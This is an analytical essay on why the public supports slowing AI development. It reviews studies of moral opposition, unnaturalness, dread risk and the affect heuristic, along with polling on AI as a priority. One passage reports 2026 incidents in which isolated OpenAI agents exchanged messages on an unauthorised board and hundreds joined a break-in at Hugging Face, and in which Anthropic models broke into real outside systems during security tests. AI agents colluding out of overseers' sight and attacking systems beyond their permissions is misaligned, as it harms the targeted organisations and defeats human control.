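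Even by that calculation, people's beliefs about risk mattered more than their disgust. Someone who agrees with "no matter how great the benefits" objects strongly, but might not keep objecting if the benefits arrived. Scott and colleagues note that many American packaged foods contain modified corn or soybeans, so many absolutists probably eat them, perhaps without knowing it.

In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France opposed such food regardless of the consequences. These people were also more willing than other opponents to engage in activism. Some arguments may still persuade them. In a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the same researchers reported that moral opposition responds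 specifically to arguments that address the moral objection.

### A hundred uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) studied unnaturalness and AI directly. It listed 100 things that people or organisations might do with AI or to it, such as using it to write emails. Each of 589 Americans considered 12 of them, so about 70 people judged each item. Participants first marked whether each item was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating (6.01), and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest (1.31).

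The researchers calculated how strongly each quality predicted an item's average acceptability with the other four held constant. They did this separately for personal uses, organisational uses and the treatment of AI systems themselves. An asterisk marks a figure that could easily be due to chance.

| Kind of item | Unnaturalness | Dishonesty | Risk | Reduced accountability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
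| Personal uses | −1.59 | −1.16 | −1.04 | −0.11* | 2.72 |
| Organisational uses | −2.62 | −2.27 | −1.64 | −0.99 | 1.05* |
| Treatment of AI | −2.74 | −2.73 | −2.01 | −0.81* | 0.26* |

Each figure is the change in acceptability if everyone ticked the quality rather than nobody. For organisational uses, then, an item that 10% more of the participants call unnatural should score 0.26 points lower. A romantic relationship with an AI robot shows how the figures combine. 97% of participants called it unnatural, 42% risky, 26% dishonest and 11% beneficial, and 12% thought it reduced accountability. Personal uses start from 3.90, so the predicted score is

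3.90 − (1.04 × 0.42) + (2.72 × 0.11) − (1.16 × 0.26) − (1.59 × 0.97) − (0.11 × 0.12) = 1.91.

The actual average was 1.89. Unnaturalness alone lowers the prediction by 1.54 points.

The close match is a weak test of the formula because this item helped to produce it. Eriksson and colleagues therefore left out one item at a time, worked out a formula from the other 99 and used it to predict the missing one. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between items, compared with 69.6% when the formula included only risk and benefit. People therefore seem to judge AI by more than its expected effects.

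The 91.4% may be misleading because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the acceptability. Someone may tick "unnatural", "risky" and "dishonest" just because she dislikes the idea of an AI teacher. The qualities would then predict acceptability very well without being the reason for it.

A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose that 80% of any item's opponents tick "unnatural", and 20% of its supporters do. Then 74% of all participants will call an item unnatural if it has 90 opponents and 10 supporters, but only 26% will if it has 10 opponents and 90 supporters. The second item seems far more natural only because more people like it. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the opponents' and supporters' percentages with equal weight, which gives 50% for both items.

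With this stricter measure, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variation, about half the original figure and slightly below the 50% threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance for their main test. But the measure may be too strict. If people oppose an item because they find it unnatural, the correction removes part of a real effect. It also gives full weight to even very small groups, such as the few people who accept AI control of nuclear weapons. The real influence probably lies between the two figures, both of which cover all five qualities and not just unnaturalness.

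Unnaturalness is also hard to separate from perceived benefit. Across the 100 items, the share of people who called something unnatural correlated at −0.62 with the share who thought it created benefit, the strongest link between any two of the qualities. People may call something unnatural partly because they see no benefit in it, or they may see no benefit in it because it feels unnatural. In the first case, some of what looks like a preference for naturalness is a judgement about benefits. Rozin could hold effects constant by making the artificial food chemically identical to the natural one, but Eriksson and colleagues could only adjust for them statistically.

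### Experience and acceptance

People with more experience of AI tend to find its uses more acceptable. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the correlation between overall experience of AI and average acceptance of its uses was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. The correlation was stronger (typically 0.34) between having used AI for a particular personal purpose and finding that purpose acceptable. People who had used AI for a purpose also tended to find it more beneficial and less unnatural.

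One explanation is that people try AI, find it useful and stop thinking of it as strange, much as Waytz and Young's last study would suggest. Another is that people who already approve of AI are the ones who try it. The organisational uses help distinguish the two, because people don't choose whether a company's customer service line uses AI. Experience still correlated with acceptance of these uses, but the typical correlation was only 0.21. This fits a mixture of both explanations, though people have some choice about where they work and which companies they deal with.

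Age may also contribute. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. If younger people also use AI more, experience and acceptance would be correlated even if neither affected the other. To find out whether using AI makes people more accepting of it, researchers would have to give AI tools to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' opinions some months later.

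In Gallup's surveys, about as many Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023, although far more people were using it by 2026. This suggests that using AI does not make people much more favourable to it. But experience may have improved opinion while bad news about AI cancelled out the effect, or people may come to accept the particular tools they use without thinking any better of the industry.

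### Moral opposition to AI

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same signs of moral opposition that Scott and colleagues had found for food. They first examined American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. According to a summary by one of the researchers, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, there were 69,890 headlines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines show how journalists write about AI, but the public may think about it differently.

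The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents said that their view would not change if the use proved safe and beneficial, that the amount of it made no difference, and that it would be wrong everywhere. According to an earlier version of the paper, most participants did not oppose using AI. If just over half of a use's opponents are unmoved by its consequences, they make up about 22% of the public for the most opposed use and 3% for the least opposed.

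In the second version, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses (AI art, AI companions and legal AI), but not for chatbots. This matters for a slowdown because a pause would affect the general-purpose models that chatbots run on, while a law against AI companions would barely affect them.

People with stronger moral opposition to AI also used it less. The researchers invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, to do a task in which using AI would help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. Avoiding AI meant giving up a practical advantage, so their earlier answers are harder to dismiss as insincere. But declining to use AI is a much smaller step than preventing other people from building it.

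Opponents usually gave practical reasons, such as harm to artists or unreliable answers. The reprinted summary describes these as rationalizations of a gut feeling. It says that when someone offers three reasons in turn and each proves weak, "you're probably not watching someone think." The main evidence is that people who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose the others, which suggested to the researchers that a single moral attitude lay behind all the answers.

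A single attitude need not be a gut feeling, though. Someone who distrusts AI companies after careful thought would also oppose AI lawyers, AI art and AI companions together. Having three reasons for an opinion is not suspicious either. Someone who keeps her opinion after one reason is refuted may be rationalising, but she may also have two good reasons left.

### From disliking a use to wanting a slowdown

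None of Eriksson and colleagues' 100 items concerned training more capable systems, or how fast companies should do it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also asked about uses. The most direct response to an objectionable use is to forbid it. A woman who thinks it wrong to marry a robot could want a law against it and otherwise not care how quickly AI improves. A slowdown might not help her, because today's robots would stay on sale. An engineer could accept nearly every use on Eriksson and colleagues' list and still want a pause because he fears that future systems will escape human control.

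Moral unease can spread from particular practices to research in general. When Waytz and Young asked 304 people to divide money among government agencies, those with a stronger aversion to playing God gave less to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and more to the Department of Defense. Such voters might want AI research slowed in universities but increased in the military.

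*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI that has experiences of its own, comes closest to measuring views on what AI developers should be allowed to build. Members of the public who used generative AI more were more likely to support developing such systems and to oppose banning them. People who were more religious were more likely to support a ban. The same people might answer differently about ordinary AI, because conscious machines raise moral problems that a faster chatbot does not.

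In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 21% of respondents preferred a ban to guardrails. Anyone who thought it wrong to build more powerful AI whatever the consequences should have preferred the ban, so if respondents answered carefully, people with that view make up at most about a fifth of likely voters. The true share may be much smaller, because the ban would end once research proved the systems safe, a condition that also appeals to people who care about consequences.

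Public support for slowing AI must therefore come mostly from something other than absolute moral opposition to building it. A milder preference for the natural could still contribute by making people a little more willing to believe that AI is dangerous, or a little less impressed by its benefits, while leaving them open to changing their minds.

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that will provide a better measure of how immovable opposition to AI is. It will test how much better, fairer or cheaper AI would have to be before each of about 1,500 American adults accepts it for decisions such as those of AI judges and autonomous weapons, rather than asking whether they would object no matter what. Someone who accepts an AI judge once it makes 20% fewer mistakes than a human judge is weighing the benefits against her objection,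 even if she would have agreed with an absolute statement. The experiment will not cover the pace of development, but the same method could measure how many lives a faster pace would have to save before people accepted it.

### Errors and values

People can prefer the natural version of two identical things without making a mistake. Many would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy because they care about who made it, but they would be wrong to infer that the original must be in better condition. Similarly, a reader can prefer a novel by a human author without misjudging anything, but if she assumes that an AI's medical advice must be worse because a machine gave it, she could be wrong.

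Philosophers have defended objections that do not depend on outcomes. Simons (2022), in *Playing God*, describes how Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel criticise genetic engineering mainly because it threatens values such as autonomy and humility, so proof that it was safe for people's health would not answer them. Similarly, a defendant may feel that only another human has the right to send him to prison, even if software would give him a fairer sentence. Calling this a bias requires showing that he departs from a standard he accepts, and a person who values human judgement for its own sake has not agreed to judge by outcomes alone.

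Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Problem with Morality* that moral conviction distorts people's thinking and hinders social progress, with the rejection of science and technology as one of their two main examples. They are right when a conviction changes what people believe about the facts. If someone rejects AI art on principle and then overestimates how much water data centres use, her estimate is biased, even if her principle is sound. But giving something up for a principle is not in itself a bias, since holding a principle sometimes requires it. How much a government should give up on behalf of those who hold a principle is a political question.

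Asking about principles directly can help identify moral opposition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, measured agreement with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The statements don't mention whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians or win battles, so they identify people who object to the weapons themselves. A comparable statement about the pace of AI might be that no company should build a mind more capable than a human one, however safe it would be. Many people who want a slowdown would probably reject this, because their concern is safety.

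Supporters of AI can be as insensitive to consequences as opponents. Scott and colleagues asked people whether genetic engineering should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits, but not whether it should be allowed no matter how great the risks. Someone who believes that people have a right to build whatever software they like might agree that AI should be allowed whatever the risks. A survey that tests only opponents for insensitivity to consequences would not distinguish this person from other supporters.

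## Dread and the perception of AI risk

Most people who want AI slowed down probably fear that it will do harm rather than object to it on principle. But people's sense of how dangerous something is often doesn't match the number of deaths it causes. In the 1970s, psychologists who studied this mismatch concluded that much of it came from dread. A dread risk is one that people feel is catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and involuntary. AI that escapes human control seems to fit this description, so dread is an obvious possible explanation for support for a slowdown. Most of the evidence for dread's influence comes from research on nuclear power and terrorism, and surveys about AI fit the explanation less well.

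### Thirty hazards and nine scales

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He compared the dangers and benefits of common activities, assuming that society had found roughly the right balance by trial and error. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit justifies eight times the risk. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

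Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues doubted that existing risks reveal what people find acceptable, so in 1978 they asked people directly. Participants rated 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists. Six scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it causes harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much people can control it and how new it is. The other three covered whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how severe its consequences are.

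Many of these ratings overlap. Hazards that people face voluntarily, for example, also tend to seem familiar and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score. A teacher might similarly find that two scores, one for mathematics and one for languages, describe most pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish well enough.

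For hazards, two scores were again enough to summarise most of the ratings. Later studies with more scales, which Slovic reviewed in *Perception of risk* (1987), produced much the same pair:

- *Dread risk* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, that threaten future generations, or that endanger some people for the benefit of others.
- *Unknown risk*, or unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, that do their harm late, or that scientists do not understand well.

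Nuclear power scored badly on almost everything. In *Rating the Risks*, which the same team published in 1979, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the most dangerous of the 30 hazards. Experts thought it much less risky. The experts' ratings closely followed each hazard's annual deaths, but laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. Laypeople's estimates of the death tolls were fairly close to the technical ones, so ignorance of the tolls does not explain the difference. For the students and League members, ratings of dread and lethality, combined with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted perceived risk almost perfectly.

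According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. This is the best reason to expect dread to raise support for slowing AI, but wanting strict regulation is different from wanting a slowdown. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred guardrails to a ban by three to one, and some of those who chose guardrails may dread AI.

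These studies also compare hazards rather than people. They can explain why the average person wants stricter rules for nuclear power than for lawnmowers, but not why one person tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast while her neighbour says the pace is about right. If everyone dreaded AI equally, dread might explain why the majority is so large, but it could not explain this disagreement.

The two factors do not always reappear. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found the usual pattern when people rated 18 hazards on the researchers' scales, but not when people judged how similar pairs of those hazards were. In the similarity judgements, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales were very different. Other researchers found that some people see the most beneficial activities as the safest, while others see many activities as both risky and highly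 beneficial. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map". The two factors summarise answers to the questions that researchers chose to ask, and those questions might miss something that matters to people about AI, such as whether they trust the companies that build it.

### Nuclear power without its name

Researchers can measure the effect of dread by hiding what a technology is while keeping its known risks the same. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) did this in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, asking 1,226 Americans to plan the country's electricity supply for 2050. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants could combine wind, solar, nuclear power, natural gas and coal with or without carbon capture, and had to meet all demand while halving the industry's emissions.

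In *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, Dove and Clark explain that all participants saw the same statistics on the risks of each electricity source, including the number of deaths in its worst accident to date. Half of the participants also saw the names of the sources, and they gave nuclear power a share of the electricity supply that was 6.6 percentage points smaller than the other half did. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation than they otherwise would.

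The name clearly made a difference, but dread may explain only part of it. "Nuclear" can also make people think of radioactive waste, expensive construction or weapons. A participant who distrusts official statistics about nuclear accidents can act on that distrust only if she knows which statistics are about nuclear power. She might also think that the worst accident so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. The 6.6 points therefore measure the effect of everything people associate with the name, and some of those associations are good reasons to choose less nuclear power.

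Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI using taxis. Participants would choose between two services after seeing their prices, waiting times and fatal crash rates, but only half would learn that AI drives one service's cars. If fewer people in that half chose that service, the AI label would have put them off for reasons other than the listed facts. This experiment is possible because self-driving cars have a safety record. No such record exists for AI that escapes human control, the danger that many supporters of a pause fear most. Researchers therefore can't show participants the true risk with the name removed, so they can't use this method to test whether dread makes people overestimate it.

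### The roads after September 2001

Fear of one danger can lead people into a greater one. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argues that this happened after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He uses "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic, to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once.

Air travel in the United States was 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and was still 12% lower in December. Meanwhile, traffic on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place, was 5.2% higher in the last three months of the year than a year earlier. It had been growing by about 1% before the September 11 attacks.

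To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000. He added nine crashes a month to that average, because the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly worse than usual. In the year after the attacks there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so the extra deaths came to

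1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595.

This is about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes (256). Gigerenzer stresses that the figure is only an estimate, because he could not rule out every other explanation.

Others have proposed several explanations besides fear of flying for the rise in US road deaths after the September 11 attacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cycles of Dread* mentions that some travellers may have avoided airports because of the new security checks. Some evidence also indicates that deaths rose only in the Northeast, along with citations for alcohol and drugs, which suggests that stress made people drive worse. A later analysis of individual states supports Gigerenzer in part, because driving increased across much of the country, and most in states with more highway per inhabitant.

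Fear had different effects in different places. After bombs on Madrid trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. After bombers attacked London's public transport in 2005, people used the Underground less and cycling accidents increased, as Ayton, Murray and Hampton reported in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (2019).

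The harm that fear causes therefore depends on what people do instead of the thing they fear. Gigerenzer could call driving the worse choice because the risks of driving and flying are both well known. Driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as taking a nonstop flight. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis and sees a less accurate doctor would be making the same kind of mistake. A country that paused AI development would be making it only if pausing were more dangerous than continuing, which can't be determined from accident statistics.

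### What Germans fear about AI

To place AI on Slovic's two factors, researchers would have to ask people how much they dread it and how well they understand it, and ask the same about older hazards such as nuclear power. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted Slovic's approach to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, but they did not ask about dread or unfamiliarity. Their results show which uses and consequences of AI seem risky to people, but cannot place AI on either factor.

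The survey covered 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the German population, and listed 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of them, so about 230 people rated each one. They rated how likely, risky and useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero is neutral and a high risk rating means that people thought the item dangerous.

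| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps criminals who misuse it | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| administers justice | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| escapes human control | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| drives cars by itself | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| diagnoses illnesses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
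| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| *Average of all 71* | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

The destruction of humanity ranked 28th of the 71 for risk, well below AI judges and slightly below AI that writes the news (50). It should have been at or near the top if catastrophe and death determined how risky AI seems. Participants thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, but they thought AI judges were even less likely. Some may have answered this way because the question was about risk to themselves, or because they did not take the idea seriously.

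Loss of control ranked much higher, in eighth place. Nearly all the items above it involve crime, war, surveillance or AI making important decisions about people. When participants chose the most important aim for governing AI, 45% picked human control and supervision, while 13% picked transparency, the next most popular. These answers suggest that the uncontrollable and involuntary parts of dread may matter more for AI than the catastrophic part. A law that keeps human judges in court might satisfy someone with such fears, even if AI development did not slow.

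### Risk, benefit and the affect heuristic

People often judge a technology by how they feel about it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes this habit, called the affect heuristic, as relying on immediate emotional feelings to assess risks and benefits. It can lead people to treat risks and benefits as a single question, so someone who feels good about AI will tend to think it both useful and safe, and someone who feels bad about it will tend to think the opposite.

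In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that the riskier people thought a technology was, the less useful they tended to think it. We might expect the opposite, because people have little reason to keep using something dangerous unless it is also useful. They accept the risks of surgery, for example, because it can save their lives. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether feelings could explain the finding. When they told people only about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, many also came to see it as less risky. The link between perceived risk and benefit was also stronger when people had to answer quickly, which makes them rely more on feeling.

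Brauner and colleagues found the same pattern for AI. Across the 71 items, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.52, and people who rated AI as riskier on average also tended to rate it as less useful (−0.64). The affect heuristic would produce these correlations, but they don't prove that feelings were responsible. AI that helps criminals really is more dangerous and less useful to most people than AI that improves their health. Someone with good reason to distrust AI companies could also expect more harm and less benefit from everything they make.

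A version of Finucane's experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that AI had discovered a new antibiotic, then ask everyone how likely AI is to escape human control. The antibiotic has little to do with that danger, so if the people told about it gave lower estimates than the rest, feelings would be a likely explanation. The affect heuristic could raise or lower support for a slowdown. Good news about medicine might lower it too much, and a scandal about fake nude images might raise it among people whose main question is whether superintelligence is safe.

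Benefits mattered more than risks in the overall ratings. With the other rating held constant, an item scored about seven points higher overall for every ten points of benefit and about five points lower for every ten points of risk. Together, risk and benefit explained 96% of the variation in overall ratings between items. Although benefits had more weight, the average risk was high, the average benefit was slightly below neutral, and only 16 of the 71 items had a positive overall rating.

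If these weights reflected cause and effect, the average item would need 28 more points of benefit or 39 fewer points of risk to become neutral overall. Part of the public's unfavourable view of AI might then come from seeing little use for it, rather than from dread. A problem with this reading is that benefit and overall rating correlated at 0.90, perhaps because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to someone who answers quickly. The weights may also depend on culture. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports on much smaller samples, in which 60 participants from China gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight, while 52 from Germany gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk.

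### Does fear fade with familiarity?

Slovic's second factor implies that AI should seem less threatening as it becomes less new. In repeated surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Americans viewed AI science more negatively than science in general, largely because of concern about unintended consequences. Their views did not improve as AI became more familiar.

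However, using a technology does not necessarily make its risks familiar. A person can write emails with a chatbot every day without learning anything about what a much stronger system might do. Slovic's concept of unfamiliarity includes whether the harm is delayed and whether scientists understand the risk, and daily use of a chatbot changes neither.

Learning about AI's risks can increase concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about the danger AI poses to humanity's survival. Their average estimate of the danger rose by six percentage points after the event. Most did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, compared with 22% of those who had known it well.

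The audience members had chosen to come, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Only 15 of them had known little about the subject. Still, the event suggests that two kinds of familiarity can have opposite effects. Using AI tools may make people more comfortable with them, while hearing the arguments may make people more worried about future AI.

### Catastrophe and everyday harms

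Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines show how worry about an AI catastrophe compares with worry about the harm AI does now. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content rather than tone. A control group read no headlines.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Only the second experiment showed any sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. Readers in that experiment rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third experiment.

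People still thought present harms, such as misinformation and job losses, were more likely than a catastrophe. More surprisingly, they thought both would have about the same impact if they happened. If people pictured the end of humanity and dreaded it, we would expect them to rate a catastrophe's impact far higher. They may have imagined something milder, or a scale that ends at ten may have left them little room to distinguish a very bad outcome from the worst possible one.

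These results are evidence against the idea that dread of a catastrophe is the main reason people support slowing AI. Campaigners who emphasise extinction have not mobilised people for long either, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). Many people could want AI slowed because of concerns about their jobs or their children's education, like the Minnesota truck driver who worried about driverless trucks.

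People's views on AI policy may depend on a harm other than the one they worry about most. A voter could worry mostly about misinformation but support a pause because of the small chance of a catastrophe, since a pause does little about the misinformation that existing chatbots produce. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and about support for AI policies, but their article reports only people's beliefs about the harms. To find out what drives support for a slowdown, researchers would have to show people each kind of headline and then ask about a particular policy, such as a two-year pause.

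### Accidents as signals

An accident can change opinion out of all proportion to the harm it does. One way to model the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people is as *N* raised to some power *a*. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If *a* is 1.5, it counts as much as

100<sup>1.5</sup> = 1,000

separate deaths. But the model breaks down for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody immediately, so its cost should be zero whatever the value of *a*, yet Slovic and colleagues describe how it affected the whole nuclear industry.

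Their explanation is that accidents also carry information about what might happen later. A train crash may kill many people but reveal little about trains, because people have known for over a century how they fail. A small accident in a poorly understood technology can signal that worse ones are possible. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) built a broader theory of why events that experts consider minor can cause widespread public concern and large economic losses.

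A strong reaction to a signal can be reasonable. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 90% chance that AI companies control their systems well and a 10% chance that they control them badly. She expects a serious break-in by AI agents in 5% of years if control is good, and in 50% of years if it is bad. Then one happens. The chance that control is bad is now

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

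A single event that hurt nobody has raised her estimate from 10% to 53%. She has made no mistake if her starting figures were sensible.

Several events in the summer of 2026 could have acted as signals of this kind. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*,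 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The Hugging Face break-in helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but it is much harder to see an effect on the public. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in September as in February and late May.

But none of those polls used the same question and the same kind of sample before and after July, so support could easily have risen or fallen by several points without the polls showing it. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may also have lowered support among Republicans while the break-ins raised it among others. Many people may never have heard of the incidents, which had no visible victims and were hard to explain.

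A survey that happened to be under way when OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed an incident could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered in the days before the news with similar people who answered in the days after. If they also asked who had heard about the incident, they could tell whether opinion stayed the same because people were unmoved or because they had not noticed.

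### When fear of the worst is sound

People can have good reasons to treat a catastrophic, uncontrollable risk as worse than an ordinary one, though calling their fear "dread" can make it seem irrational. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such risks, points out that experts concentrate on estimates of deaths, while laypeople also consider the potential for catastrophe, whether anyone can control the danger, and the threat to future generations. A person who considers these factors may still estimate the deaths correctly.

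Compare two technologies. One kills 8,000 people every year. The other has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the same, because

8,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000.

If a technology that causes accidents and one that could kill everyone have the same expected annual deaths, an expert who looked only at that number would rate them as equally risky. But engineers can study the accidents and make the first technology safer, as they have done with cars, whereas nobody would be left to learn from the second one's disaster. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Preferring the first technology is therefore reasonable even for someone who feels no dread.

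Laypeople's fear of nuclear power in the 1970s also rested partly on a factual belief about how many people it could kill. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately, and had put the odds against such an accident in the next year at two million to one. People who believed the higher figures had reason to want strict regulation. If they were wrong, it was about how bad a disaster would be, and evidence could in principle have corrected them.

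*Big bang, low bar* applies similar reasoning to AI, in reply to critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop discussing a future "AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good argument for studying the chance that AI escapes human control, and perhaps for making large sacrifices to reduce it, but it does not establish that a pause would reduce that chance.

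To distinguish dread from a reasoned fear of catastrophe, researchers could check whether support for a pause falls when they tell respondents that a catastrophe is less likely. If support were almost as high at a stated chance of one in a billion as at one in ten, dread would be a plausible explanation, though some respondents might not believe the numbers.

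## Remote dangers and underestimated growth

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but hardly any mention it when pollsters ask them to name the country's most important problem. Campaigners for AI regulation often explain this gap by saying that people underestimate how fast AI will improve, assume that its worst dangers are far away, and avoid thinking about death. If they are right, these biases reduce public demand for a slowdown. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate growth, but much weaker evidence that reminders of death change political opinions. They have hardly tested either effect on views of AI.

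### Where AI ranks among public priorities

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants more public pressure for AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But when asked about AI alone, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

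Surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how important AI is to the public. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First, in which AI ranked ahead of immigration and energy security. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), about a third of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote. But when Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 Americans to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody mentioned technology of any kind. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, and AI was not among the common answers.

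| Survey | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July 2026 | Most important problem, in people's own words | Under 1% (all technology) | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | One issue for candidates to discuss, in voters' own words | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Most important issues in their vote, with several allowed | 35% | Economy, 85% |
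| Public First, reported June 2026 | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third | Immigration, lower than AI |

Few people name AI when a survey asks for only one or two answers and offers no list to choose from, but the same is true of other serious problems. In Gallup's July survey, the environment and climate change together got 1%, and so did unemployment. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than climate change, guns or abortion. That is compatible with Gallup's figures, because an issue can outrank all three and still be far behind the cost of living.

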